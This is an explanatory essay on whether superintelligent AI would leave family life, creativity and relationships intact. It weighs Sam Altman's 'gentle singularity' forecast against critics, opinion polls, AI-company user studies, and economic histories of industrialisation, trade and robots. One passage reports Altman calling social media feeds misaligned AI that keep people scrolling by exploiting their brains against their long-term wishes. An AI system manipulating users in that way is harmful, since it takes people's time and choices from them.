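# Will AI leave family life, art and personal relationships intact? The evidence so far and the arguments about superintelligence

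## What is said to stay the same under superintelligence?

The constancy claim is the view that family life, art, play and personal relationships will stay largely the same even if artificial intelligence (AI) transforms the economy. Its best-known statement is in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short blog essay published in June 2025 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines improve machines and things change too fast for people to predict. Altman wrote that people in the 2030s will still "love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes".

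Later in the essay, Altman predicts that researchers may build high-bandwidth links between brains and computers, and that some people will probably "plug in", but many others will go on living in much the same way. He expects this constancy partly because humans are "hard-wired to care about other people" and are interested in each other's thoughts and actions, but hardly in those of machines. He calls this a long-term advantage that people have over AI. Because the claim is about what people want, it could hold even if machines were better than people at everything. For example, a listener would still want to hear a friend's song even if a machine had written a better one. Altman offers no evidence for the claim, but researchers can now test whether people really care so little about machines.

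Altman hedges the forecast heavily. He writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", which is only a possibility and covers a single decade. Straight after the line about families and lakes, he says that in other very important ways the 2030s will probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant, robots to build more robots, whole classes of jobs to disappear and the social contract to change gradually. He also makes the good outcome depend on governance, wide access to the technology and solving the alignment problem, which he describes as getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term. He suggests that family, creativity and play may stay the same, but says little about why they would when other important things change. The sentence about hard-wiring comes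 closest to an argument, and it is also the only place where he drops both the "may" and the time limit.

Altman has an interest in people believing all this, which is a good reason to test the claim but not a reason to think it false. James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, has some sympathy with the "gentle" thesis because important technologies have usually taken a while to get from the lab to the market. But in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he read Altman's essay as a well-timed answer to public worry about AI and jobs.

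### Superintelligence, transformative AI and the state of things in December 2026

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the first term describes capability and the second describes effects, AI can meet one definition without meeting the other. AI well short of superintelligence might transform the economy, while a superintelligent system that hardly anyone used would leave daily life unchanged for a time.

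When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, Altman expected it to upend the software industry quickly. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, which the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself. He has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list as he has for twenty years. This inertia gives the constancy claim some support that the 2025 essay left out, but only for a while, because people may keep a habit only until the alternative becomes easy.

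AI is now far more capable than it was when Altman wrote. An AI-written proof has settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, and *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the disarray this caused among mathematicians. OpenAI's systems have also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Altman discussed that work and large swarms of AI agents in an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). OpenAI still describes superintelligence as a future development, most recently in *People must remain in control of the future*, its call of 30 November 2026 for limits on how far such systems may surpass people. So nobody has yet lived alongside superintelligence, and every statement about family life under it is a forecast based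 on weaker systems, older technologies or theory.

### How low is the bar?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, answered Altman's essay passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He agrees with the sentence about families and lakes, so long as the reader notices the "may", but objects that it claims very little. People in 1000 BCE loved their families, made things, played games and swam in lakes, and people in 100,000 BCE plausibly did too. If their lives count as "not wildly different" from ours, Mowshowitz argues, Altman has said little more than that people will be alive in the 2030s.

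Altman could accept the comparison, and perhaps what matters most in a life is the same now as it was three thousand years ago. Someone who believes that will find the forecast true and comforting, but the forecast is then compatible with almost any amount of change. Between 1000 BCE and today, most people stopped growing their own food, learned to read, moved to cities and came to expect that their children would survive. A reader who is told that life in 2038 will resemble hers at least as much as a Bronze Age villager's did learns very little about whether her own marriage, friendships and evenings will look familiar.

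Mowshowitz also disputes the historical argument behind Altman's forecast, which is that people found new jobs and new things to want after the Industrial Revolution and will do so again. He replies that earlier machines were tools that widened what their users could do, whereas Altman is describing systems that would be smarter and more capable than their users. AI would therefore do any new jobs too, "except insofar as the thing doesn't count unless a human does it". Mowshowitz also doubts that people can adapt to every change, since some changes kill people and others take away the resources they need to live or compete.

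His exception deserves more attention than he gives it, because much of the constancy claim depends on it. Economists use the idea of a human-intrinsic good, meaning a good or service that by definition requires a person to provide it, such as a concert by human musicians. Mowshowitz's example is chess. After computers overtook the best human players, a human and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone for a short period, until the human stopped adding anything. People still play each other without computer help, since a game in which computers chose both players' moves would lose its meaning. Mowshowitz uses the example to mock the idea that humans will "merge" with AI, but it is also decent evidence for Altman, because people kept playing after computers had completely surpassed them. It is less clear how far the example applies to family life. Hardly anyone ever needed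 a chess game to come out well, whereas families provide many things that somebody does need, such as dinner, a lift to the doctor, or an answer to a frightened question at night.

On the freedom to live as before, Mowshowitz compares refusing to plug in to refusing to own a phone or a computer, but says it would be far more extreme, and the technology would also compete for your job. He then partly retracts this, since people who stay unplugged may not lose that much if AI working alone does every job better anyway.

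### Four tests, and a bedtime story

Much of this disagreement is about what "the same" means. It could mean at least four things, and an ordinary example shows how they differ. In it, a parent reads a bedtime story to a four-year-old in a home where an AI system can read any book aloud in any voice, answer every question about it and invent a sequel on request.

1. People still do the activity. Some parents go on reading to their children. Altman's list of families, games and lakes claims this much, and it is the standard that Mowshowitz finds too low, since a parent who read one story a year would meet it.
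2. It fills as much of their lives. Suppose the parent used to read every night and now reads on Sundays, leaving the other six nights to the machine. Bedtime reading has survived and most of it has gone. The hours could also move the other way, because a parent with no job to get up for might read for longer. Time diaries, in which people record what they did through the day, can measure this.
3. They need other people for it. A four-year-old who wants a story today has to find somebody who can read. With the machine in the room she does not. She may still prefer her father, and he may read exactly as often as before, but on the night when he is tired or the two of them have quarrelled she can get the story without him.
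4. It still matters to them. Parents read to children partly to be close to them and partly to prepare them for school and, much later, for work. If nobody has to read well to earn a living, the practical reason weakens and closeness has to justify the evening alone. Perhaps it does so easily. Counting minutes will not tell us.

An activity can keep its place in people's lives by some of these standards and lose it by others, and this has happened before. The economist Alex Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that before industrialisation, people personally knew the weaver who made their shirt and the baker who made their bread. People still wear shirts and eat bread as much as they did then, but they no longer need to know the weaver, and most of them did not mind that change.

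Altman's essay looks more uneven when each statement is judged by the standard it bears on. The remark about hard-wiring concerns whether people will keep wanting one another, while a passage about work concerns whether activities will keep mattering. Altman writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs are fake, and he hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look very fake to us and feel "incredibly important and satisfying" to the people who do them. Here he accepts that an activity can seem useless to an outsider and still matter to the person doing it.

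Altman says much less about time, and his best example suggests that AI can take it away from family life. He describes social media feeds as misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what those people want in the long run. People can lose an evening to a feed without loving their families any less. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a summary for Chinese readers of a July 2026 interview, reports that Altman said he opened TikTok to study it for Sora, OpenAI's video product, scrolled for three hours, and eventually had to delete the app. In the same interview, he predicted that people in a world with superintelligence would be busier than they are now. If he is right, people could value family life as much as they do today and still spend fewer hours on it.

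### The rival answers

The main positions locate the change in different parts of life, so more than one of them could turn out to be right.

Altman argues that little of what matters most will change. He expects superintelligence to transform work, science and wealth, but he thinks people will carry on with family, creativity and play because they care about each other more than about machines.

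Imas expects that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will grow richer in real terms and spend more of their money in what he calls the relational sector, the part of the economy where the person providing a good or service is part of its value. This sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, craftspeople and artists. He leaves open whether workers' overall share of national income will fall.

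Tyler Cowen, also an economist, thinks people won't spend their days idly petting sheep and playing the flute until the distant future, if ever. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, he argued that people will first have to rebuild practically every human institution, and that this work will leave them "drenched in meaning" and worn out. He expects more leisure eventually, but at 64 he does not expect to see it unless AI greatly lengthens his life.

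The philosopher Dan Williams expects superintelligence to make people need each other less. In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, a talk for a general audience that he calls speculative, he predicts that the largest effects will come from superintelligent tools that serve human interests "too well", and he sets aside the fear of hostile machines.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about AI, imagines a "solved world" in which nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose, and asks what the point of human existence would then be. People there could still have families, play games and swim in lakes, yet feel that their lives had lost their point. Bostrom also supposes that human nature has become fully malleable by then, so people could change even the hard-wired concern for one another that Altman relies on.

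## What do people expect AI to do to relationships, creativity and purpose?

Most Americans expect AI to affect the parts of life that Altman thinks it will leave intact. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a nationally representative poll of 1,505 US adults, which Elon University in North Carolina conducted from 14 to 18 May 2026 and published that September. In the poll, 69% said AI would weaken the bonds between people (33% said a lot, 36% somewhat), and 64% agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose. While 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, another 45% expected it to within five years. Only 16% thought it would never affect them significantly.

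A respondent could give all of these answers and still agree with Altman that people in the 2030s will love their families. The question doesn't specify whether weaker bonds mean that friends see less of each other, need each other less or care less about each other. The answers about purpose concern whether the things people do will still matter to them, and Bostrom doubts that they would in a world where nobody's effort is needed.

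The 64% is less reliable than it looks, because Rainie and Anderson gave respondents only two statements to choose from. In one, AI replaces people "in most tasks" and so "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". In the other, AI frees people from "most routine tasks" and lets them find greater purpose. The shares choosing each statement, 64% and 36%, add up to 100%, so people who were undecided or expected no change had to pick one, which probably raised both figures. Both statements also assume that AI will do most tasks, or most routine ones, so neither fits someone who expects it to do much less.

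In the same poll, Rainie and Anderson also asked how confident respondents were that people would keep their sense of motivation and purpose as AI advances. Of those asked, 46% were not confident, 15% were, and about four in ten were somewhere in between. The comparison with the forced choice is loose because the wording differs, but pessimists outnumber optimists by about three to one on this question and by less than two to one in the forced choice. The forced choice therefore probably exaggerates how many Americans have a firm view about purpose, but it doesn't seem to exaggerate how far they lean towards pessimism.

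Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, had already found similar pessimism using questions that allowed a neutral answer. In its September 2025 report, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues found that 53% of US adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected an improvement and 16% expected neither. Far more also expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships than to improve it.

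*Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (Axios, 2025) reports that most of Pew's respondents thought AI should play no role in relationships, religion or creative tasks, though 74% thought it should play one in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime. This partly supports Altman's view that people care about each other and not about machines. But Altman infers what will happen from what people want, and a good part of the public seems to doubt that inference, since it wants AI kept out of close relationships and expects AI to damage them anyway.

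Americans have also grown more worried. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. These are mostly opinions about something like today's chatbots, and hardly any are about superintelligence. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in February what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

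Pew found less concern about AI in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed than in the United States, where half of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). The question covered daily life in general, so we can't tell from it whether people elsewhere also expect weaker friendships.

Many technology specialists share the American public's worries, except about creativity. For *Being Human in 2035*, a 2025 report, Elon's researchers asked about 300 experts how AI would change human traits over the following decade. The experts mostly expected harm to empathy, deep thinking and the sense of purpose, but more of them expected creativity to improve than to suffer. Elon's April 2026 report on human resilience drew on technology pioneers, policymakers and scholars. According to Rainie and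 Anderson, these experts argued that individuals could not protect their own agency without an urgent overhaul of institutions. The public has the most confidence in technology companies, which 39% expect to be very or extremely effective in helping people adapt, compared with 34% for colleges. For both expert reports, Elon invited people who then chose whether to answer. Because they were not a random sample of any profession, their arguments are more useful than the percentages who held each view.

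### What people say about their own lives

People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Good Faith Media reported in *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) that 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one. For their own lives, the figures were 31% and 23%. The gap is even wider between forecasts about people in general and what users say has already happened to them.

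| | What US adults expect for people in general | What users say about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 69% expect AI to weaken human bonds (Rainie and Anderson) | Chatbots help 6%, hurt 7%, do neither for 35%, as shares of all adults (Pew Research Center) |
| Creativity | 53% expect people to think less creatively, 16% more (Kennedy and colleagues) | 45% of users report improvement, 8% decline (Rainie and Anderson) |
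| Critical thinking | 55% are not confident that people will keep it, 15% are (Rainie and Anderson) | 42% of users report improvement, 8% decline (Rainie and Anderson) |
| Purpose | 46% are not confident that people will keep it, 15% are (Rainie and Anderson) | 5% of users feel useless very often or always when they think about AI (Rainie and Anderson) |

Pew's figures on relationships cover all US adults, only about half of whom use chatbots. Among the users who answered, nearly three-quarters had noticed no effect either way. Pew's respondents were also less positive about creativity than Elon's. In Pew's survey, 21% of all adults said chatbots had helped their creativity and 11% said chatbots had hurt it, a ratio of about two to one. In Elon's poll, users who reported improvement outnumbered those who reported decline by more than five to one.

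Chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's Elon University survey said that chatbots had taught them new things, inspired them to make something better than they could have made alone, and given them better advice than friends or family might have. But 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts when using chatbots, 39% felt at times that they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated. While 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, only 8% said their critical thinking had got worse. If the same users answered both questions, at least three in ten said they were too dependent but reported no such decline. They may think the dependence does no harm, or they may find it easier to admit to a bad habit than to a loss of ability.

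Several things could explain the gap between the forecasts and these reports. People often think that a technology or a television programme will sway others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect, and polls on almost any new technology are prone to it. Chatbot users are also a self-selected group, since people who find chatbots useless or unpleasant tend to stop using them. But the forecasts could be right even if every user is telling the truth, because they concern a future in which AI will be more capable and include harm from other people's use. If a woman starts taking her troubles to a chatbot, her sister loses those conversations whether or not she uses one herself. A survey question about how chatbots affect the sister's own relationships may easily miss that loss.

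People also mention these worries less often when nobody suggests them. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude. In the resulting study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries described their hopes for AI and then said how its development might go against what they valued. Claude sorted the answers into categories. About 12% raised a loss of meaning or the devaluing of human creativity, and 11% raised isolation, dependence or other harm to wellbeing. Worries about AI giving unreliable answers (27%) and about jobs (22%) were much more common. Anthropic's interviewees had to think of a worry themselves, whereas the 64% in Elon's survey agreed with one they had read. The two groups also differ, because Anthropic interviewed only AI users. Kirchner, in *AI Use*,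 an article for the German technology site heise, points out that this biases the results but also means that the interviewees know what they are talking about.

Some interviewees wanted AI so that they could have more of the life that Altman describes. For 11%, the main hope was time for family, friends, hobbies and rest. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. But a user in South Korea had talked to Claude when a friendship became strained, and lost the friend. In all, 16% of interviewees mentioned emotional support as a benefit, including 13% who had experienced it. Emotional dependence worried 12%, including 5% who had seen it for themselves. Those who valued the support were three times as likely as others to fear the dependence. This overlap suggests that people don't divide simply into optimists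 and pessimists, although Anthropic asked about hopes first, which may have influenced later answers.

Concerns also differed by region, at least among the Claude users interviewed. In East Asia, 13% worried about losing meaning and 18% about losing the ability to think, both slightly above the averages for all regions, while worries about regulation and surveillance were less common there than in any other region. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that AI may still feel abstract where it has not yet entered people's daily work. If so, more people in those places could become concerned as AI spreads.

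### How people use AI, and how much

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) compared how Claude users were doing with how they used Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with records of their activity. Users rated their life satisfaction, as well as their capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. Europa Press's *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) traces the last three to self-determination theory, a psychological account of what people need to thrive.

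Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that minutes, active days and numbers of conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four ratings, even among the heaviest users. Anthropic found a stronger association with what it calls intentionality, meaning whether people feel that they use AI by choice and keep control over it. Intentionality had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capabilities and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two ratings have in common, so intentionality shares about 8% of its variation with how people rated their relationships.

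Comparing how people use AI with how much they use it is also not entirely fair. Users rated both their intentionality and their wellbeing, so anyone who tends to give high ratings would push that correlation up, whereas Anthropic took the amount of use from its own records. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted for generous raters, intentionality's links with self-knowledge and relationships held up, but those with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened. The records also cover only Claude, so someone who talks to ChatGPT all evening and opens Claude once a week would count as a light user.

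Anthropic found that users' relationships were mostly stable. In March, 60% of users rated theirs positively, the lowest share for any of the four measures, and the follow-up group's ratings did not change significantly over the six months. Anthropic also interviewed 578 users about relationships, and Huxiu reports the breakdown. AI had not changed how 48% of them related to others. Some used it to handle their emotions and understand other people (10%) or to prepare for conversations (8%). But 7% had begun asking AI for help they would once have sought from a person, 4% used it in place of some emotional exchanges with other people, and 5% reported friction or distance.

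The only rating to fall significantly was capability, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. It fell three times as much, by 0.27, among users aged 18 to 24. Anthropic notes that many young people start a new job or course in September, and it found no sign that changes in their use of Claude explained the fall. The follow-up group also agreed less than before that they controlled how much they used AI and used it by choice. This may matter more than the small fall in capability, because that sense of control was the factor associated with better wellbeing.

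Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it has an interest in finding that heavy use does no harm. It did publish the unflattering results about its young users, but it wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and only 28% of the original group answered the second survey. Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, who said validated measures would have been "fairly easy" to use and doubted that the results apply more widely. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest but said the findings matched what he had seen. The study had no comparison group of people who do not use Claude, so it cannot show whether the same ratings would have fallen anyway.

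Anthropic says the study cannot show cause. People who feel close to others may find it easier to use AI deliberately, while those who feel cut off may open a chatbot without thinking when they could have asked a friend. The same problem affects more alarming results. *Could daily AI chatbot use be linked to higher depression symptoms?* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) describes a survey of more than 20,000 US adults in which people who used generative AI every day had more symptoms of depression. The chatbots may have made them feel worse, but people who already feel low may also be more likely to use them.

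Researchers can separate these possibilities by deciding at random who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Their drop in loneliness was still present two weeks after they started using AI again.

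Hardly any of these people had been using ChatGPT as a friend, and 84% used it most often for productivity. During the two weeks, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, much as the 7% in Anthropic's interviews had once done. This is a reason to be careful with the 48% who told Anthropic that nothing had changed, and with the large majority of Pew's users who saw no effect on their relationships. People can report a quarrel over a chatbot much more easily than a conversation with a colleague that never took place because they asked the chatbot instead. The experiment is also limited because participants knew they were giving up AI, which may have led them to make plans with friends or to describe themselves as less lonely.

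## What did earlier technologies do to family life?

Machines have changed how people earn a living several times before, so we can check the claim that family life will stay the same against what happened to families then. The economist Betsey Stevenson examines several of these changes in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025). She expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to outperform people at intellectual tasks much as the steam engine outperformed them at tasks that needed strength. When physical strength lost its value as a source of income and status, she argues, families and communities changed along with the economy. She thinks few people would deny that humanity ended up better off, though the change harmed many people.

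### Factories, farms and children

In Britain, the benefits of industrialization took decades to reach ordinary families. Between about 1760 and 1840, output per head rose while workers' wages, adjusted for prices, barely changed. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels, who co-wrote the *Communist Manifesto*. Stevenson estimates that the typical person born when the new machines were taking off had stopped working before people like them gained anything. Families also crowded into cities where coal smoke and poor sanitation killed many, and infant mortality in England and Wales hardly improved until the 1870s.

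Eighty years is a short time in economic history but longer than most people's adult lives. Altman's forecast about families covers only the 2030s, and a family living through a bad transition would find little comfort in knowing that its great-grandchildren will do well.

The new factories also employed children. Parliament responded with the Factory Act of 1833, which banned factory work for children under nine, limited the hours of older children and required some schooling during the working day. Stevenson describes such laws as guardrails that made factory production compatible with family life. If she is right, family life adjusted to the machines partly because politicians intervened.

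In the United States, machines later removed much of the need for children's work on farms. By the start of the twentieth century, parents could let their children work less, and more young Americans went to school than in comparable economies. Stevenson credits the spread of high schools with creating a protected adolescence and new ways to gain status. But she stresses that this depended on families sharing in the income gains, since parents who need a child's earnings can't easily send that child to school.

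Parents presumably loved their children before and after these changes, but they came to need their children's work much less. Families now supported ten-year-olds for years, when children of that age had previously helped to support the household.

### Machines in the home

Household appliances are a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because they entered the home and did work that family members had done for each other. According to Stevenson, before washing machines, vacuum cleaners and factory-prepared food, women worked from dawn to dusk, washing and mending clothes by hand, often after making them, beating rugs outdoors and cooking from raw ingredients. In theory, the machines should have given them a great deal of free time.

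At first, families instead wanted cleaner floors, whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. In 1965, after the machines had arrived, mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together did by 2011. We can't tell from that figure how much of the work came from higher standards, because Stevenson gives no comparable figure for the years before the machines, and some of the hours must have gone on jobs that no machine could do.

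Many women also began to doubt the point of housework, which had become less necessary but not much less tiring. In 1963, Betty Friedan called the resulting unhappiness "the problem that has no name". She argued that women should build their lives around education, civic life, creative pursuits and, for many, paid work. The share of women in paid work or looking for it rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. But Germaine Greer warned that judging women by their careers instead of their housekeeping was just another narrow measure of worth. Stevenson also reports that women's own ratings of their wellbeing fell as their roles changed in the 1970s and 1980s.

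Economists disagree about how much household appliances contributed to women's move into paid work. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) reviews the competing explanations. Jeremy Greenwood and others consider the spread of appliances between 1930 and 1950 a key cause, both in those decades and later. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz emphasise better contraception, which encouraged women to invest in education and careers. Stefania Albanesi and Claudia Olivetti point to medical progress that made childbirth safer and motherhood easier to combine with a job.

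These causes could all have contributed, and the timing makes them hard to separate. Appliances were widespread by 1950, yet mothers were still doing those 32 hours of housework fifteen years later. If the machines did free women for paid work, the delay was long enough for contraception, medicine and politics to have their own effects. Women had also faced limits on owning businesses, opening bank accounts and taking many kinds of work, so saving time on housework did not necessarily enable them to get a job.

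Stevenson expects AI to follow a similar course in offices, where people will first have to produce more, faster and to a higher standard, and will get free time only later, if at all. During that first stage, an office worker who still answers messages at eight in the evening because AI has made answering quick would see less of her family.

### How a lost job reaches the family

Appliances changed families by changing work in the home, and machines and trade have also changed them by removing jobs. The share of American adults who were married fell from 72% in 1960 to half in 2014. People usually attribute this to women's gains in rights and the growing acceptance of divorce, as CNN (2017) noted, but some researchers think the loss of men's jobs also played a part.

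Two main theories link men's work and pay to marriage. In the economist Gary Becker's theory, couples gain from specialising, with the higher earner (usually the man) doing more paid work and the other doing more at home. As his pay falls towards hers, they gain less from marrying. The sociologist William Julius Wilson, who wrote about poor Black neighbourhoods, put more weight on how many men have secure work. Where few do, women have less reason to marry, whatever they earn. In both theories, some couples never marry and others split up. Some of the children they would have had within marriage are born outside it or not at all.

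Comparing rich and poor towns is a hard way to test this because they differ in so many other ways. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) therefore used a shock from abroad, the surge in Chinese exports after China's market reforms. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local job markets and used each market's 1990 industries to calculate how much Chinese competition it faced up to 2014. Two places with equally large manufacturing sectors could be affected very differently, depending on whether China began to export what they made. To rule out causes within the United States, they relied on the part of the import growth that also appeared in eight other rich countries. They also split each shock by how many men and women worked in the affected industries.

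Import growth over an average decade lowered young men's earnings more than young women's. Young women who lost work mostly went into education, while more young men ended up neither working nor studying. Young men's death rate also rose relative to young women's, mainly because of drugs and alcohol, HIV and homicide. The share of women aged 18 to 39 who were married fell by about one percentage point. Fewer women had children, but marriage fell more than motherhood, so a larger share of mothers were unmarried and more children lived in poverty.

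The study's most informative results separate shocks to men's jobs from shocks to women's jobs. When a shock of the same size fell entirely on men's jobs, marriage fell by 3.6 points. When it fell on women's jobs, marriage rose by 2.0 points, and births also rose. General pessimism about the local economy would not produce these opposite results, so they are good evidence that the balance between men's and women's prospects affects whether people marry.

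Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition accounts for only 2.4 percentage points of the 16.7-point fall in marriage among young women between 1990 and 2014, or about a seventh. It accounts for a larger share of the rise in child poverty, 1.6 of 4.0 points.

Anelli and colleagues applied a similar method to industrial robots, which resemble AI more closely because machines replaced workers. They followed 741 local job markets from 2005 to 2016 and estimated each one's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry used. They then used the spread of robots in nine European countries to isolate technical progress from other changes in the United States. An extra 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers lowered men's income by 5.8%. The estimated fall for women was 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. More women joined the workforce. Overall employment rose,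 probably because robots took well-paid factory jobs while lower-paid service jobs were growing.

| | Chinese imports (Autor and colleagues) | Industrial robots (Anelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shock | About the average rise over a decade | 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers |
| Whom the marriage figures cover | Women aged 18 to 39 | Men and women aged 16 to 50 |
| Married | 0.95 points lower | 0.4 points lower, not distinguishable from zero |
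| Divorced | 0.2 points lower (includes widowed and separated) | 0.9 points higher |
| Living with an unmarried partner | 0.2 points lower | 0.4 points higher |
| Births | 1.5 fewer per 1,000 women | No overall change, but fewer within marriage and more outside it |

Anelli and colleagues mostly report relative changes, which sound larger than the absolute ones. They report that robots increased divorce by 9%, but only about one person in ten in their data was divorced to begin with, so the change is less than one percentage point. Births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%, again from low starting points. The country added only about 1.1 robots per 1,000 workers over the period. If the effects are proportional to the number of robots, the average place saw changes a little over half as large as those reported.

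Still, the results barely changed when the economists looked only at people who had not moved house in the past year, or when they accounted for Chinese imports. And the places that later got more robots had not already been changing in the same way in the 1980s.

In both studies, marriage suffers when men's earnings fall relative to women's, although only the import study shows a clear fall in marriage. Chinese imports left more young women without any partner at home, whereas robots seem to have moved couples from marriage to living together. This may be because robots left more people in work than imports did, so more couples could afford to set up home together, but the studies also cover different years and ages.

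Better jobs for men may not reverse these changes. When a coal boom brought well-paid work to Appalachia in the 1970s, marriage rates rose. When fracking for oil and gas brought such work to other regions decades later, people had more children but did not marry more. Anelli and colleagues suggest this may be because social norms had changed. A technology could therefore help move people away from one kind of family, and they might not go back to it even if the jobs returned.

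### Will AI do the same?

AI would have to affect jobs before it could affect families in this way, and the evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no widespread job losses up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers had mainly cut back on hiring young people, and departures had risen little.

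Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them.

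Findings from other countries differ. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. Yet total employment at firms that used AI intensively was not significantly different from that at other firms. In Canada, employment generally grew in both exposed and unexposed occupations between November 2022 and December 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later study by the same agency reached a similar conclusion about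 young people. The French finance ministry's economists think it is too early to measure the total effect, partly because firms have adopted AI only modestly (DG Trésor, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026).

Even if AI does take many jobs, families may not respond as they did to robots and imports. Those shocks hit men's earnings hardest, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women are more exposed to AI on average. When Chinese competition hit women's jobs, marriages and births went up. If AI had the same effect, the rise in marriages would be little comfort. In Becker's theory, marriage becomes more attractive in such cases partly because women can earn less on their own, so more women would marry because they needed the money.

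AI might instead lower the earnings of men and women together. If couples care mainly about the difference between their earnings, as in Becker's account, marriage need not decline much. If women want partners with secure work, as Wilson thought, marriage would still decline. Neither Autor and colleagues nor Anelli and colleagues can tell which theory is right, because in both of their cases men became worse off both in absolute terms and relative to women.

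The age of the workers affected also matters. Factory closures hit many people who already had a spouse and children, whereas a shortage of first jobs affects young people, most of whom have neither. If the shortage continues, people may marry later, but a wave of divorces seems less likely.

Both studies also compare places that a shock hit hard with places it mostly missed. A man who lost his factory job in 2003 was poorer than before and poorer than men elsewhere who had kept theirs. Under superintelligence, nearly everyone might lose their job at once, and the whole society might be far richer. Being out of work might then do little harm to a man's chances of marrying, since it would no longer set him apart. That would support Altman's view if people without jobs received a decent share of the wealth, but the Engels pause is a reason not to assume they would.

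### What lasted

People kept forming families through all of this, but later and in different ways. The averages that Autor and colleagues report imply that between 1990 and 2014, the share of American women aged 18 to 39 who had never married rose from 35% to roughly 55%, and the share with children at home fell from 53% to about 45%. Some of these women will have married or had children after 39, so part of the change is delay. Among mothers in the same age group, the unmarried share rose from 24% to about 40%. Robots and imports explain only a modest part of these changes, and contraception and changing laws and attitudes surely explain a good deal more.

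All of these figures are compatible with Altman's line about people loving their families. The past supports the constancy claim if it means only that people will still have families, but counts against it if it means that families will look and work much as they do now. The biggest change was in how much people depended on each other. Parents stopped relying on their children's earnings, and wives came to rely less on their husbands'.

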